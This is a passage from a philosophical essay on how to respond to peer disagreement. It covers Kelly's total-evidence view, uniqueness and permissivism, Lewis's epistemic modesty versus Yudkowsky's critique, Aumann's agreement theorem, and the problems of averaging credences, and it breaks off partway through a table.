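Kelly now thinks that a peer's opinion counts, but he rejects the equal-weight view because he thinks it leaves the original evidence with no role. Suppose the evidence you share with a peer supports a credence of 0.2 in some hypothesis. You judge it correctly and have a credence of 0.2, while your peer greatly overestimates it and has a credence of 0.8. On the equal-weight view, you should both move to 0.5 whether the evidence supports 0.2, 0.6 or 0.8, since only the two opinions affect the result. Kelly agrees that your peer should lower their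 credence a lot and that you should probably raise yours a little, but he finds it implausible that you should both revise by the same amount when only one of you has made a mistake.

Kelly compares this with finding that two of your own beliefs contradict each other. You would not automatically drop both, because one may be much better supported. He also points out that other people's opinions become evidence in the same way as anything else. A forecaster's prediction is evidence of rain if it tends to rain when she predicts it, just as litmus paper turning red is evidence of an acid. Kelly therefore sees no justification for counting only the opinions and ignoring the other evidence.

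In Kelly's next case, two people both reason badly. The evidence supports a credence of 0.3, but yours is 0.7 and your peer's is 0.9. You meet and split the difference at 0.8. According to Kelly, the equal-weight view implies that 0.8 is now the reasonable credence for both of you. Neither of you had a justified credence before you met, and he doubts that you could acquire one merely by comparing two mistakes. He adds that if opinions replace the evidence when there are two of you, they should also replace it when you are alone. Noticing that your credence is 0.7 would then make 0.7 the right credence for you, however you arrived at it.

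On Kelly's alternative, the total-evidence view, either the original evidence or people's opinions can dominate. If a friend says your share of the bill is $450, the total on the bill outweighs her opinion. If a great many reliable people independently commit the same fallacy, their agreement can make their conclusion reasonable even though no good argument leads to it. The opinions must be independent because someone who holds a view because her teacher did adds little to the evidence that the teacher's opinion already provided. Kelly mentions a generation of philosophers in which nearly all trained at Oxford accepted the distinction between analytic truths (true by meaning alone) and synthetic ones, while most trained at Harvard rejected it.

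When two peers disagree, Kelly expects the reasonable credence to lie between what the original evidence supports and 0.5, so between 0.2 and 0.5 in his example. He thinks the two opinions make the evidence as a whole less one-sided, even though they are equally strong and support opposite conclusions. This needs more explanation than he gives. In ordinary probability theory, equally strong and opposite pieces of evidence cancel out completely, which is why two doctors who disagree about a patient should return to the 70 per cent base rate for the illness. But the doctors both accept the base rate, whereas Kelly's peers disagree about how much their evidence shows. Their disagreement is a reason to doubt any answer to that question, including the correct one. Kelly does not say how much this doubt should affect the credence.

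Cohen (2013), in *A Defense of the (Almost) Equal Weight View*, replies that the equal-weight view is a version of the total-evidence view. Everyone agrees that you should believe what your total evidence supports, and the dispute is about what it supports once it includes a peer's dissent. Cohen defends equal weight fully for someone who began with the correct credence, but only tentatively for someone who did not. Kelly's example of the two bad reasoners shows why the second case is harder. Suppose each should first correct her own credence to 0.3 and then split the difference with the other's stated credence. The one who began at 0.7 should then move to 0.6, midway between 0.3 and 0.9, and the one who began at 0.9 should move to 0.5, midway between 0.3 and 0.7. They would then have different credences on the same total evidence.

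Another reply is that splitting the difference is the right response to a disagreement but does not repair an earlier mistake. Kelly objects that in the first case you and your peer would then both have a credence of 0.5 on the same evidence, yet only yours would be reasonable. But two people can hold the same belief on the same evidence when only one of them holds it for good reasons. One juror may think the defendant guilty because of the fingerprints, and another because of his face. I think this answers Kelly's objection, but it also means that following the equal-weight view is not enough to make your credence reasonable.

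In practice, you can't easily tell whether you are the one who reasoned well. Kelly admits that good and bad reasoning may feel the same, but denies that this gives them the same standing. The effect on accuracy depends on how well people can tell them apart. A credence can be scored by its squared distance from the truth (1 if the claim is true, 0 if it is false), so lower scores are better. If you are right in half of your disagreements and keep a credence of 0.8 in your own answer, your average score is 0.34, compared with 0.25 if you move to 0.5. But if you could recheck the evidence and pick the right answer seven times in ten, a credence of 0.7 in that answer would bring your average down to 0.21. Elga's rule would also let you use 0.7 if you knew beforehand that you could do this. Kelly's and Elga's views differ when you have no such record and only the evidence in front of you.

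Kelly thinks his view also escapes Elga's bootstrapping argument, because he does not recommend favouring yourself whenever you disagree. He gives the example of a classmate who seems sensible at the first seminar meeting but then defends one weak argument after another. By the end of term you may reasonably stop regarding him as your peer, provided his arguments really were weak and you were not too dogmatic to appreciate them. If the equal-weight view implies that you could never learn from the disagreements themselves that he is not your peer, Kelly considers that a fault in the view.

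Philosophers disagree about how to classify the total-evidence view. Turnbull and Sampson, in *How Rational Level-Splitting Beliefs Can Help You Respond to Moral Disagreement*, call it non-conciliatory because it sometimes lets you keep your original view. Others call it a mild form of conciliationism because a peer's dissent usually has some effect. Worsnip (2014), in *What Disagreement about Disagreement?*, argues that moderate versions of conciliationism and non-conciliationism converge.

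### Trusting yourself more than your peer

On Kelly's views, your reasoning counts for more only if it is good. In reply to the bootstrapping argument, Enoch says that a disagreement may lower your trust in your peer more than it lowers your trust in yourself, regardless of who reasoned better. He argues that you cannot treat yourself as merely one "truthometer" (a device with a certain probability of getting the truth) among others. This asymmetry disappears if you have a particular reason to distrust yourself, such as being drunk. Enoch does not think of the asymmetry as favouring yourself, because if you believe that Horse A won and your peer denies it, your reason for trusting her less is that Horse A won, not that the belief is yours. He also doubts that philosophers can say much about peer disagreement in general, because the right response depends on how well justified your background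 beliefs are.

Enoch is right that you can't assess anyone without relying on some of your beliefs, but you don't have to rely on the one in dispute. You can judge your friend's arithmetic from a hundred past bills that you both later checked with a calculator, without considering tonight's bill. *When Self-Trust and Peer-Trust Collide* rejects Enoch's asymmetry as a general principle but allows that a more modest version could survive, though only in rare and unrealistic cases. White (2009) asks whether you should regard your own opinions as an outsider would, like thermometer readings. It seems that you could then trust them over your peer's only if you already had reason to think yourself more reliable, but he suggests on probabilistic grounds that your situation may be better than that.

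Ralph Wedgwood argues for a basic trust in your own intuitions, especially about morality. If it strikes you that torturing someone for fun is wrong, that intuition can lead you directly to believe it. Another person's intuition can affect your belief only if you first learn that she has it and judge how far to rely on it. Wedgwood thinks that everyone has to begin by trusting some of their own intuitions without independent proof that they are reliable, and that nothing comparable requires you to trust a stranger's. It can therefore be rational to give your own intuitions more weight, even though the stranger can rationally do the same with hers.

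This explains well where trust has to start, but it applies less to someone you already have grounds to trust. You can read the thermometer on your own wall directly, but you must phone a neighbour to learn what hers shows. If you know the two are equally accurate, having to phone is no reason to prefer yours. So Wedgwood's argument is strongest where people lack an agreed record of who has been right, as they often do in ethics, and much weaker in the restaurant case.

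On Jennifer Lackey's justificationist view, you should move substantially towards your peer if your belief was only moderately justified, as when you divide a bill in your head. You may hold firm if you have a high degree of justified confidence and also, as Turnbull and Sampson explain, a "symmetry breaker", something that shows you are better placed than your peer after all. One example is knowing that you are sober and sincere, which Christensen used to explain the $450 case.

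Christensen's lottery example shows why Lackey needs both conditions, since you were justifiably almost certain that the ticket had lost but should still become much less confident after the disagreement. Defenders of equal weight can therefore say that the symmetry breaker alone justifies keeping your confidence in other cases. Your knowledge that you are sober does not depend on the disputed sum, so they can use it too. Lackey's first condition still helps to explain when such knowledge matters. If your friend disagreed about a difficult sum, you would assume that one of you had made a mistake, and would not wonder whether she was drunk.

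### Whether the evidence allows only one answer

The arguments so far assume that the evidence supports one particular credence. This is Feldman's uniqueness thesis, on which exactly one level of confidence is rational for any body of evidence and any claim. Permissivists hold that the same evidence can support more than one credence. Kelly is a permissivist, but he grants uniqueness for the sake of argument in both the case of the two peers at 0.2 and 0.8 and the case of the two bad reasoners.

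If permissivism is true, Kelly has a simpler objection to equal weight. Suppose your credence in a hypothesis is 0.7, your peer's is slightly lower, and each of you has recognised all along that the other's credence would also be reasonable on this evidence. When you meet, you learn nothing that counts against either of you, so Kelly sees no reason for you to change your credence. You could then both be reasonable in giving the other's opinion no weight, whereas on the right-reasons view at most one of you could. He thinks defenders of equal weight have to deny that such a case is possible, which commits them to uniqueness.

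Uniqueness is a strong commitment. The philosopher Gideon Rosen thinks it obvious that jurors can disagree over a hard case without any of them being unreasonable. Uniqueness looks even less plausible for credences, because it means that 0.7 might be exactly right and 0.69 a mistake. Yet the equal-weight view needs credences, because if the only options are belief, disbelief and suspension of judgement, no option lies between an atheist's view and an agnostic's. If their credences in God's existence are 0.1 and 0.5, both can move to 0.3. In Bayesian terms, where people start with prior probabilities and update them on the evidence, uniqueness implies that only one set of priors is rational. Kelly notes that even Bayesians who want strict limits on priors seldom go that far.

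White, who does not endorse uniqueness, has given what Kelly considers the most formidable arguments for it. One of them concerns a pill that makes you believe or disbelieve a claim at random. If you know that the evidence permits either attitude, it is hard to say why studying the evidence would be a better way to reach the truth than taking the pill. The argument is stronger against the view that the same evidence can permit opposite beliefs than against the view that it can permit any degree of confidence from 0.65 to 0.7.

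As Justin argued with the example of the two copy-editors, the equal-weight view may not need uniqueness. Cocchiaro and Trpin (2025) develop a similar reply in *The puzzle of scientific disagreement*. On a moderate permissivism, the evidence allows a limited range of credences, so a peer's dissent may be a sign that yours is outside the range. Even if both of your credences are within it, her dissent is a sign that one of you is less accurate. Following Christensen, Cocchiaro and Trpin argue that this alone is a reason to change your credence.

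A permissivist with a credence of 0.7 can answer that, by her own standards, she should expect 0.7 to be the most accurate credence. Her opponent will say that this expectation comes from the assessment her peer disputes. Whether she or her opponent is right matters little when the peers' credences differ by 0.05. If the credences were as far apart as 0.2 and 0.8, both could be rational only if the evidence were extremely permissive.

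### Keeping a belief you have reason to doubt

Some philosophers think that doubt about your reasoning should not always change your belief. Level-splitting is the view that a belief can stay justified while you justifiably doubt that your evidence supports it. Suppose Christensen's drugged doctor is among the 1 per cent who still get the dosage right. On this view, she is justified in believing her figure because it follows from the patient's weight and the other facts in the notes, even though she has good reason to think she has probably miscalculated.

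Turnbull and Sampson set out two objections by Sophie Horowitz to believing a claim while thinking that the evidence does not support it. First, someone who does this has to think she was lucky to reach a true belief, since in her view she did not reach it by judging the evidence correctly. Second, she has to conclude that her evidence is misleading, since it fails to support something she takes to be true. It can be rational to think this about your evidence, but here she could avoid being misled by giving up the belief she considers unsupported.

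Turnbull and Sampson defend a belief that they think avoids both objections. In their example, Peyton and Brenna regard each other as peers in ethics. Peyton thinks eating animals is wrong. Brenna thinks it is permissible, partly because their culture accepts it, which Peyton considers irrelevant. Peyton can believe that eating animals is wrong while admitting that the considerations Brenna counts as relevant do not support this conclusion. Turnbull and Sampson think this lets her keep her view with humility.

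Peyton avoids Horowitz's objections, but only because she has no doubts about her own reasons. She thinks that her considerations support her belief and that a different set, which she rejects, would not. The doctor's situation is harder because she has to doubt her own calculation.

Maria Lasonen-Aarnio has given the best-known defence of keeping a belief in a case like the doctor's. She doubts that a warning about your reasoning can always destroy the justification, or even the knowledge, that good reasoning gave you. But she concedes that someone who ignores a reliable warning can deserve criticism for showing a bad disposition. If a hundred doctors took the drug and each trusted her own figure regardless, about 99 would be trusting a wrong one. The doctor whose figure is correct has the same disposition, so we can criticise her for it without saying that her belief is unjustified.

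Lasonen-Aarnio's concession gives defenders of equal weight much of what they want, because people study the philosophy of disagreement partly to learn how to respond before they know who is right, and for that purpose it matters most which dispositions are good. But the concession does not establish the conciliationist claim that the doctor's belief loses its justification. Nor does it show that the best disposition after an ordinary disagreement is to move one's confidence all the way to the midpoint between the two opinions, since the warning about the drug is a far stronger reason for doubt than one peer's dissent.

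### Scientists who hold firm

Cocchiaro and Trpin point out that philosophers of science are often more tolerant than epistemologists of people who hold firm in a disagreement. They call this conflict the puzzle of scientific disagreement. Their main example is from the first months of the COVID-19 pandemic, when Johan Giesecke, an adviser to Sweden's public health agency, and Neil Ferguson, who led the pandemic response team at Imperial College London, drew different conclusions from much the same data. They disagreed about what proportion of infected people would die and whether strict measures would greatly change the number of deaths in the long run. Given their credentials, each could plausibly regard the other as a peer, and both stuck to their views in public. Most epistemologists would say that both should have become less confident.

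The case for holding firm is that it can benefit the research community. Joseph Priestley kept defending the phlogiston theory of combustion despite strong evidence against it, and many naturalists resisted Darwin's theory until they died. Such people may be unreasonable as individuals but still help their field explore alternatives and understand them better. Cocchiaro and Trpin report that Kevin Zollman used computer models to show that a community is less likely to settle too early on a mistaken consensus when some of its scientists resist evidence against their favoured theory. Michael Strevens argues that scientists who want credit more than truth can have a similar effect, because they spread themselves over more research programmes.

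Cocchiaro and Trpin do not think either norm always takes priority. Two friends who disagree about whether a distant car was a Jeep or a Land Rover will probably get no further evidence, so they should conciliate. Two teams with rival explanations of a rare disease can expect more evidence, so it may be better for each to pursue its own explanation until it arrives. The stakes also matter, because Giesecke and Ferguson were influencing policy, and several studies have found that stricter measures would have significantly reduced the human toll in Sweden. Cocchiaro and Trpin leave the puzzle open, though they think the two men may well have been reasonable to hold firm.

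The historical examples and the models are better evidence about what scientists should work on than about what they should believe. A team can give its hypothesis a credence of 0.3 and still spend five years testing it, because the result would be valuable and nobody else is doing the work. If scientists work this way, a community can have the variety of research it needs without anyone being overconfident. In practice, though, people may not put years into an idea they think is probably false, and funders may not pay them to. If only believers will do the work, a scientist who follows the equal-weight view may improve her own accuracy but leave a promising hypothesis untested.

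## Deferring to the balance of informed opinion

Philosophers usually test the equal-weight view on two people, but most disputed questions have hundreds or thousands of informed people on each side. If you give each of them the weight you gave your friend at the restaurant, your own opinion hardly matters. Gregory Lewis accepts this consequence in *In defence of epistemic modesty* (2017), where he defends strong modesty on nearly every question. He thinks you should weigh your own conviction alongside the opinions of your peers and superiors, and count it for no more than that of one other peer.

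Almost everyone accepts some modesty. If you think the bin collection is on Thursday and find on Tuesday morning that all your neighbours have put their bins out, you should reconsider. Nick Beckstead goes further and suggests starting from the common sense of well-informed people and departing from it only for good reason. On Lewis's view, even your good reasons carry little weight unless other competent people find them good too.

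### One voice among many

Lewis begins with two peers, Adam and Beatrice, who argue at length about whether a tree is an oak and end with credences of 0.8 and 0.4. Oliver has never seen the tree, but he knows both figures and that the two are peers. He should settle on 0.6. If Adam and Beatrice argue about ten thousand trees, Oliver will make smaller errors on average by splitting the difference than by always siding with one of them. Lewis thinks Adam and Beatrice should also split the difference.

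Adam may protest that he has looked at the leaves and Oliver hasn't. Lewis replies that Adam's 0.8 already reflects his reading of the leaves. If Adam averages the compromise of 0.6 with his own 0.8, he gets 0.7, which gives his opinion three times the weight of Beatrice's. Kelly would object that the leaves themselves may favour one of them, but he concedes in his example of the mathematician that this objection weakens as the number of opinions grows.

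Lewis compares brains with crude thermometers, which become more useful when you average several readings. If people guess how many sweets are in a jar and their errors are independent, the average of ten guesses has about a third of the typical error of one guess, and the average of a hundred has about a tenth. This reduction depends heavily on independence. If the correlation between any two people's errors is 0.25, the average of ten guesses still has 57 per cent of one person's typical error, the average of a hundred has 51 per cent, and adding more people can never bring it below half.

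Lewis thinks your own view should count for almost nothing when other people know far more than you do. If you have a sundial and someone else has an atomic clock, you go by the atomic clock rather than average the two readings. His working rule is to find the people most likely to be experts on the question and believe what they agree on. If they are divided, you should have little confidence in any answer.

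Much of Lewis's essay is about people who think they are exceptions. Someone who becomes a confident Keynesian after a few months of reading macroeconomics has taken a side in a dispute that divides career macroeconomists, and an outsider would learn almost nothing from that person's opinion. Lewis also cites a poll of 38 American economists who were about evenly split on whether a minimum wage puts low-paid workers out of work, and who leaned towards having one overall. A student may learn in an introductory course that it must put them out of work, but the economists all know that argument, so they probably also know something that the student doesn't.

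You might instead have evidence that the experts have not seen. Lewis recommends forecasting what they would think if you showed it to them, and adopting that forecast as your credence. You can then publish the evidence and see whether you were right. If the experts hardly change their minds, you should conclude that the evidence was weaker than you thought. He adds that people who decide at this point that the experts are too biased to understand them are usually wrong.

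### What Aumann proved

To support the claim that Adam and Beatrice should share a credence, Lewis cites a 1976 theorem by the economist Robert Aumann. Aumann proved that two perfectly rational people with a common prior must have the same credence in a claim if their credences are common knowledge. They have a common prior if they would agree on the probability of every possibility before either had learned anything. Their credences are common knowledge if each person knows both credences, each knows that the other knows them, each knows that the other knows this, and so on without end.

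Two people can know each other's credences and still disagree. Suppose someone draws a card at random from four, numbered 1 to 4, and you and a friend each consider whether it is either the 1 or the 4. You learn only whether the card is low (1 or 2) or high (3 or 4), and she learns only whether it is the 4. If the card is the 1, your credence is a half, because it could be the 1 or the 2, and hers is a third, because it could be the 1, the 2 or the 3. You can work out her credence, since you know that the card isn't the 4. She can work out yours, since it would be a half whether the card was low or high. But she doesn't know that you know hers. For all she can tell, the card is the 3, in which case you wouldn't know whether she had seen the 4.

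Suppose she now tells you that her credence is a third. You already knew that, so you reply that yours is still a half. If the card had been the 3, you would have known that it was high, and her answer would have ruled out the 4, so your credence would have dropped to zero. Your reply therefore rules out the 3 for her, and her credence rises to a half as well.

The general proof has the same structure. If both credences are common knowledge, then it is also common knowledge that the truth lies in some set of possibilities where each of you would have the same credence whatever private information you had received. Suppose that yours is 0.7 and hers is 0.4. Your information divides the set into parts, and the claim's probability is 0.7 in each part, so it is 0.7 in the whole set. Her information divides the same set differently, and the probability is 0.4 in each of her parts, so it is 0.4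 in the whole set. But on a common prior the claim has only one probability in that set, so your credences must be equal.

The theorem does not require the two people to settle on the average of their credences. Lewis uses an example from the software developer Hal Finney, in which two coins have landed heads and two people have each seen a different one. Each reports a credence of a half that both coins are heads. Both should then become certain, since anyone who had seen tails would have reported zero. Lewis concedes that simple averaging fails in such cases, though he expects a more exact rule to give much the same results as averaging in ordinary ones.

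Real people do not meet Aumann's conditions. Few of us could say what our priors are, and permissivists deny that rational people must all have the same ones. We also make mistakes in weighing evidence, so you can't infer exactly what someone has seen from the credence they state. If you thought your friend might be bluffing or bad at counting cards, you could learn little from her stated credence of a third. Common knowledge also requires each person to trust the other's honesty and rationality, to be sure that the other trusts theirs, and so on.

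In "Are Disagreements Honest?", the economists Tyler Cowen and Robin Hanson review later theorems with weaker assumptions and find that honest truth-seekers with common priors should still not knowingly disagree. Yet people knowingly disagree all the time, even after hearing each other out. Cowen and Hanson explain this by saying that each person starts by assuming he reasons better than others, although he would criticise anyone else for assuming it. They conclude that most lasting disagreements show that people overrate themselves and are not being honest about it, perhaps not even with themselves.

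If half of a group is 90 per cent confident of a claim and the other half is 90 per cent confident that it is false, the average credence in the truth is only 0.5, so the members are too confident on average. But you can infer little from this about any particular member. Some may have good evidence that they are better judges than the rest, and Lewis and his best-known opponent disagree mainly about what you should make of such evidence in your own case.

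### When the experts have no reason to be right

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about decision theory and rationality, published *Inadequate Equilibria* in the same autumn as Lewis's essay. He accepts Aumann's theorem but thinks modest people draw the wrong lesson from it. Ideal reasoners come to agree because each is trying to work out the truth and treats the others' opinions as part of the evidence. Moving your credence towards other people's only imitates the result. Similarly, an all-knowing being would have credences close to 0 or 1, but you wouldn't learn anything by making your own more extreme.

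Yudkowsky instead asks what happens to people in an institution when they are right or wrong. He defers completely to the market on the price of a large company's shares over the next few months. Thousands of clever people look for errors in that price, and anyone who finds one can make a fortune by trading on it, which corrects the price. A committee sets monetary policy at the Bank of Japan. Its members earn no bonus if the economy grows, and an outsider who spots a mistake can neither profit from it nor correct it. An expert body in that position may be right, but it would not be surprising if it were badly wrong for years.

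Yudkowsky's first example is also Japan. He had come to believe, from economists whose blogs he trusted, that the Bank of Japan was creating far too little money. A friend asked how he could claim to know this, since he was not an economist and had been wrong about other contrarian ideas. Within a month of their exchange, Haruhiko Kuroda became the Bank's governor and the Bank set out to double the money supply. Yudkowsky reports that real output, which had been tending to fall, then grew by 2.3 per cent.

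One period of growth is weak evidence that the policy worked, because output can rise for many reasons. The example is also only a limited problem for modesty. Yudkowsky admits that Nobel laureates had criticised the Bank too, and he was following economists with good records of prediction. A modest person could have reached the same conclusion by comparing the committee with its professional critics, without assessing the economics.

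In Yudkowsky's second example, there were no experts to follow. His wife had severe seasonal depression, and sitting in front of a medical lightbox had not helped, though a winter trip to Chile had. He reasoned that she needed more light and put up 130 bright bulbs at home for about $600. He could find no published study of the idea. Her symptoms mostly disappeared in the first winter and were milder than before in the second, when she spent most of her time under fewer lights.

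A single patient with no comparison group can't show that the bulbs were the cause, and Yudkowsky says he would be moderately surprised if the treatment worked reliably. But the example is about whether to try something. A modest person could have put the chance of success at one in ten and still have spent the $600, given how ill she was. If modesty stops people from running cheap tests, they have confused how confident they should be with what they should do.

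Yudkowsky's third example is about a time when he should have deferred. He and his colleague Anna Salamon disagreed about how to teach people to ignore sunk costs, meaning costs they can no longer recover. He wanted to write a careful script for volunteers to read out, and she wanted to improvise a lesson and see what happened. He spent about two months on the script, and it failed. Since then he has hesitated to disagree with her once she has heard his reasons. He points out that he had the better public record at the time, so advice to trust the person with the better record would not have helped.

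Yudkowsky thinks modest people have no good argument for the rule they rely on, which is that you should judge your own reliability by the average for some broad class, such as everyone who thinks they reason well, and ignore whatever distinguishes you from the rest of it. In his example, if a third of the moments when people think they are awake occur in dreams, the rule implies that you should now have a credence of one third that you are asleep. But you have plenty of evidence that you are awake, and it is still evidence even though dreamers can't use it.

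This is a good objection to the rule, but Lewis doesn't hold that rule. He gives more weight to better judges, so he can accept evidence that you are one of them. He denies that finding a fault in the experts is such evidence, and wants to know how you are better than they are. If ideology distorts economics, it probably distorts amateur economics too, and the professionals still know more. Even if you could show that philosophers' opinions about consciousness are worthless, you would still have to consider thoughtful people outside philosophy, who may not agree with you either.

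Another of Yudkowsky's objections concerns religion. He once met a man who wanted everyone to treat all brains as equally good receivers of the truth, and asked him why he didn't then believe in God, as most people do. The man answered, "Just no." Yudkowsky replied that anyone who may say this about God may also say it about a disputed theory in physics. In answer, Lewis gives theism a credence of about 0.1. He discounts most of the popular support because believers did not reach their view independently, and he discounts philosophers of religion because people who already believe are more likely to choose that field. After these discounts, he finds that better-informed people tend to be atheists, with some impressive exceptions. He reasons similarly to reach about 0.005 for the resurrection of Jesus and one in a million for extrasensory perception. These figures are not absurd, but they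 rest on many of his own judgements about whose opinions count, and he grants that choosing the right experts can come close to judging the question for yourself.

Lewis also doubts that institutions are as bad as Yudkowsky's theory allows. A drug company wants evidence that its product works, and such evidence is easier to get if it does work. He argues that even before psychologists discovered how many of their published findings failed to replicate, a published hypothesis was more likely to be true than one picked at random. Bad incentives usually weaken the connection between expert opinion and the truth without reversing it. To do better than the experts, you need a more reliable method, and knowing that theirs is flawed doesn't give you one.

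Lewis has a similar reply to stories about outsiders who turned out to be right. He thinks the contrarians he has seen praised for their judgement are right more often than chance would predict, but still wrong more often than not. Suppose the experts are mistaken on one question in ten, but on three in ten of the questions where a particular contrarian attacks them. When she attacks, your credence in the expert view should fall from 0.9 to 0.7, which is a large drop but not enough reason to adopt her view. A three in ten chance that the experts are wrong may still be enough to justify spending money on her idea. Lewis offers no data on how often contrarians succeed, so this part of his case depends on his impression of a small circle of people.

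A modest person is slow to recognise a new truth because she waits for her peers to accept it. Lewis admits that this delay can be terrible when the truth is that slavery is wrong, but he answers that modesty also protects people from waves of mistaken enthusiasm, which he thinks are more common.

Yudkowsky's theory of institutions is open to misuse. In *Living in an Inadequate World*, a chapter of the book, he warns that a sloppy reasoner will decide that physicists belong to a broken academic system and can't be trusted about the Higgs boson. Someone who finds failure in every institution he examines has learned nothing about any of them. *Book review* (2017), on the blog Bayesian Investor, argues that if the average voter could easily see how to repair an institution, someone would probably have repaired it, so people who claim to see the solution need decent evidence that their judgement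 is above average. This is close to Lewis's demand, which suggests that the two sides disagree less about principle than about how often someone can meet that demand.

Yudkowsky also suspects that people like modesty for reasons unrelated to truth. He describes someone who liked physics but trained as a nurse because she was sure to succeed at nursing, and says that most people he advises in person need to be told to attempt more. He thinks many people also feel offended when someone of low standing attempts something important, and that "who are you to know better?" often expresses this feeling. As he acknowledges, explaining why people hold a view doesn't refute it. One could explain his own view in a similar way, since most people enjoy thinking that they know better than the experts.

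### How modest people mislead each other

If everyone in a group is modest, the group can lose the independent opinions that made deference sensible. Suppose five people guess in turn how many sweets are in a jar that holds 80. Each forms an impression, averages it with all the numbers announced so far, and announces the result. The first person's impression is 160, and everyone else's is exactly right.

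| Person | Impression | Number announced | Average of impressions so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 160 | 160 | 160 |
| 2 | 80 | 120 | 120 |
| 3 | 80 | 120 | about 107 |
| 4 | 80 | 120 | 100 |
| 5 | 80 | 120 | 96 |

Four people judged the number correctly, yet all four announced 120. They went wrong by treating the announcements as separate guesses, when each one already included those before it. The first guess makes up half of every later announcement, however many people take part. If a hundred people had impressions of 80, they would still announce 120, although the average of all the impressions, including the first, would be about 81. A newcomer would see almost everyone agreeing on 120 and mistake that for strong evidence.

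Lewis gives an example with credences. Adam's impression is 0.8, and Beatrice's and Charlie's are both 0.4. Beatrice averages hers with Adam's and reports 0.6. Charlie then averages 0.8, 0.6 and 0.4 and gets 0.6, although the average of the three impressions is about 0.53. He has counted Adam's opinion one and a half times. In principle Charlie could work backwards to Beatrice's impression if he knew whom she had listened to and how she had combined the figures, but nobody can keep track of this in a large community.

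The remedy, as at the restaurant, is to report your impression but act on your adjusted credence, the one you hold after allowing for what other people think. In the jar example, every later person would announce 80, and the fifth would privately believe 96. Lewis calls the two figures your credence "by my lights" and your credence "all things considered", and thinks the first is usually more useful to make public. The economist Scott Sumner, one of the bloggers Yudkowsky trusted about Japan, makes a similar distinction. In his research he tries to reach conclusions independently of the consensus, but he says that someone with the power to set policy should carry out the consensus view rather than their own.

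Separating the two figures also helps to reduce free-riding, because people who defer in private can still look for the experts' mistakes. Lewis thinks you can argue publicly that the experts are wrong while privately thinking that you are probably mistaken, much as a team can test a hypothesis it thinks is probably false. He admits that people who make great discoveries may need to be overconfident.

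The remedy works only if people form their impressions before they hear anyone else's. If you learn that a respected colleague guessed 160, your own guess may rise without your noticing, and you will then report it in good faith as independent. Lewis sees something like this in the rationalist and effective altruist communities he was writing for, whose members try to reason well and do as much good as they can. He complains that they are too confident when they disagree with outside experts and too deferential towards a few admired figures within their own communities.

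Daoust, in *Should Agents Be Immodest?*, imagines 99 jurors who see the same evidence, don't discuss it, and each reach the right verdict 90 per cent of the time. If their errors are independent, a majority vote is right over 99.99 per cent of the time. If one juror is right 90 per cent of the time and the other 98 only 60 per cent of the time, the majority is still right about 98 per cent of the time. The best juror should therefore defer to the majority, even though the other jurors are all less reliable.

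Each juror therefore knows that the jury's way of judging the evidence is better than her own. Daoust calls her modest if she still uses her own, a different sense of the word from Lewis's. Many philosophers think this is incoherent, like relying on a consumer magazine that recommends trusting a rival instead. Daoust argues that it is permissible for people with limited time and attention. If assessing the evidence by one person's standards takes a juror five minutes, using all 99 jurors' standards would take her more than eight hours. She can instead vote by her own standards, wait for the verdict and then believe it. If the jurors gave up their own standards because the jury's were better, there would be no reliable jury to defer to.

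Daoust considers whether jurors could vote as if they believed what their own standards support, without actually believing it. He replies that courts ask jurors to be sincere, and that people would stop trusting a jury that convicted a man whom none of its members thought guilty. Lewis's separation of impressions from credences is close to the arrangement Daoust is wary of, but a jury need not lose credibility by adopting it. A juror who votes on her honest reading of the evidence tells the court what it needs to know, even if she suspects that the other jurors will outvote her and be right.

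A majority verdict is less reliable when jurors defer to one another before voting. If three jurors are each right 90 per cent of the time and err independently, the majority is right 97.2 per cent of the time. If the second and third jurors instead follow the first, the verdict is unanimous but right only 90 per cent of the time. A jury of 99 who all follow the first to speak is also right only 90 per cent of the time.

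## How far to move, in theory and in experiments

A jury can combine its members' verdicts by counting votes, but two people who compare credences need a pooling rule, a formula that turns their figures into one. The equal-weight view seems to call for averaging. When you are nearly sure of $43 and your friend is nearly sure of $45, averaging leaves you with a credence of about a half in each, as Christensen recommends. But averaging gives the wrong result in many other cases, including some of Christensen's own examples. Psychologists have also studied, for longer than philosophers have, whether people become more accurate in practice when they give someone else's opinion as much weight as their own.

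### What averaging gets wrong

The general form of averaging is linear pooling, which Pettigrew (2018), in *Aggregating incoherent agents who disagree*, sets out alongside its main rivals. Each person has a credence *c* and a weight *w*, the weights add up to 1, and the pooled credence is

*w*₁*c*₁ + *w*₂*c*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*c*ₙ.

With two people and weights of a half, this is the ordinary average. The rival views differ in the weight a person gives herself, which is close to 1 if she is steadfast and 0 if she defers completely.

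Christensen described a doctor who calculates a dosage and, allowing for her own possible errors, has a credence of 0.97 that it is correct. An equally good colleague calculates it separately and gets the same dosage, with a credence of 0.96. If the doctor averaged the two credences, hers would fall to 0.965, even though her colleague had confirmed her answer. Easwaran, Fenton-Glynn and colleagues (2016), in *Updating on the Credences of Others*, make the same point about a horse race. If you and your friend each have a credence of 0.8 that Horse A won, you should both become more confident when you compare notes, but the average is still 0.8. Changing the weights doesn't help, because a weighted average always lies between the highest and lowest credences being averaged.

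Averaging credences before learning new evidence can also give a different result from averaging them afterwards. Suppose Anna and Ben are considering whether a suspect is guilty and whether his fingerprints are on the door. Anna has a credence of 0.4 that he is guilty and his prints are there, and 0.1 that he is innocent and his prints are there. Ben's credences are 0.02 and 0.08. If they learn that the prints are there, Anna's credence in his guilt becomes 0.8 (0.4 out of 0.5) and Ben's becomes 0.2 (0.02 out of 0.1), so the average is 0.5. If they average first, their shared credences are 0.21 and 0.09, and when they learn about the prints, their credence in his guilt becomes 0.7 (0.21 out of 0.3).

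The results differ because Anna thought it five times as likely as Ben did that the prints would be there. If the two average first, her opinion about the suspect's guilt therefore counts five times as much as Ben's once the prints turn up. This would be sensible if you were sure that one of them had exactly the right credences but had no idea which. The discovery should then make you think it was probably Anna, and 0.7 would be the right answer. But in that case averaging after the discovery would be a mistake, and the rule permits that too.

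If you average your credence with each peer's in turn, the result also depends on the order in which you meet them. In an example from Easwaran and colleagues, your credence is 0.3 and your two peers' credences are 0.5 and 0.8. Averaging with the first and then the second leaves you at 0.6. The opposite order leaves you at 0.525, and averaging with both at once leaves you at about 0.533. Cohen's remedy is to keep a running average over everyone you have met so far. You would then have to remember, for each of your beliefs, how many people had already influenced it.

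Jehle and Fitelson (2009), in *What is the “Equal Weight View”?*, found that averaging can make two people accept something that both had rejected. Their example is abstract, but its figures also fit two doctors judging whether a patient took a certain drug and whether he will recover.

| | First doctor | Second doctor | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Took the drug, recovers | 0.10 | 0.55 | 0.325 |
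| Took the drug, does not recover | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.225 |
| No drug, recovers | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.225 |
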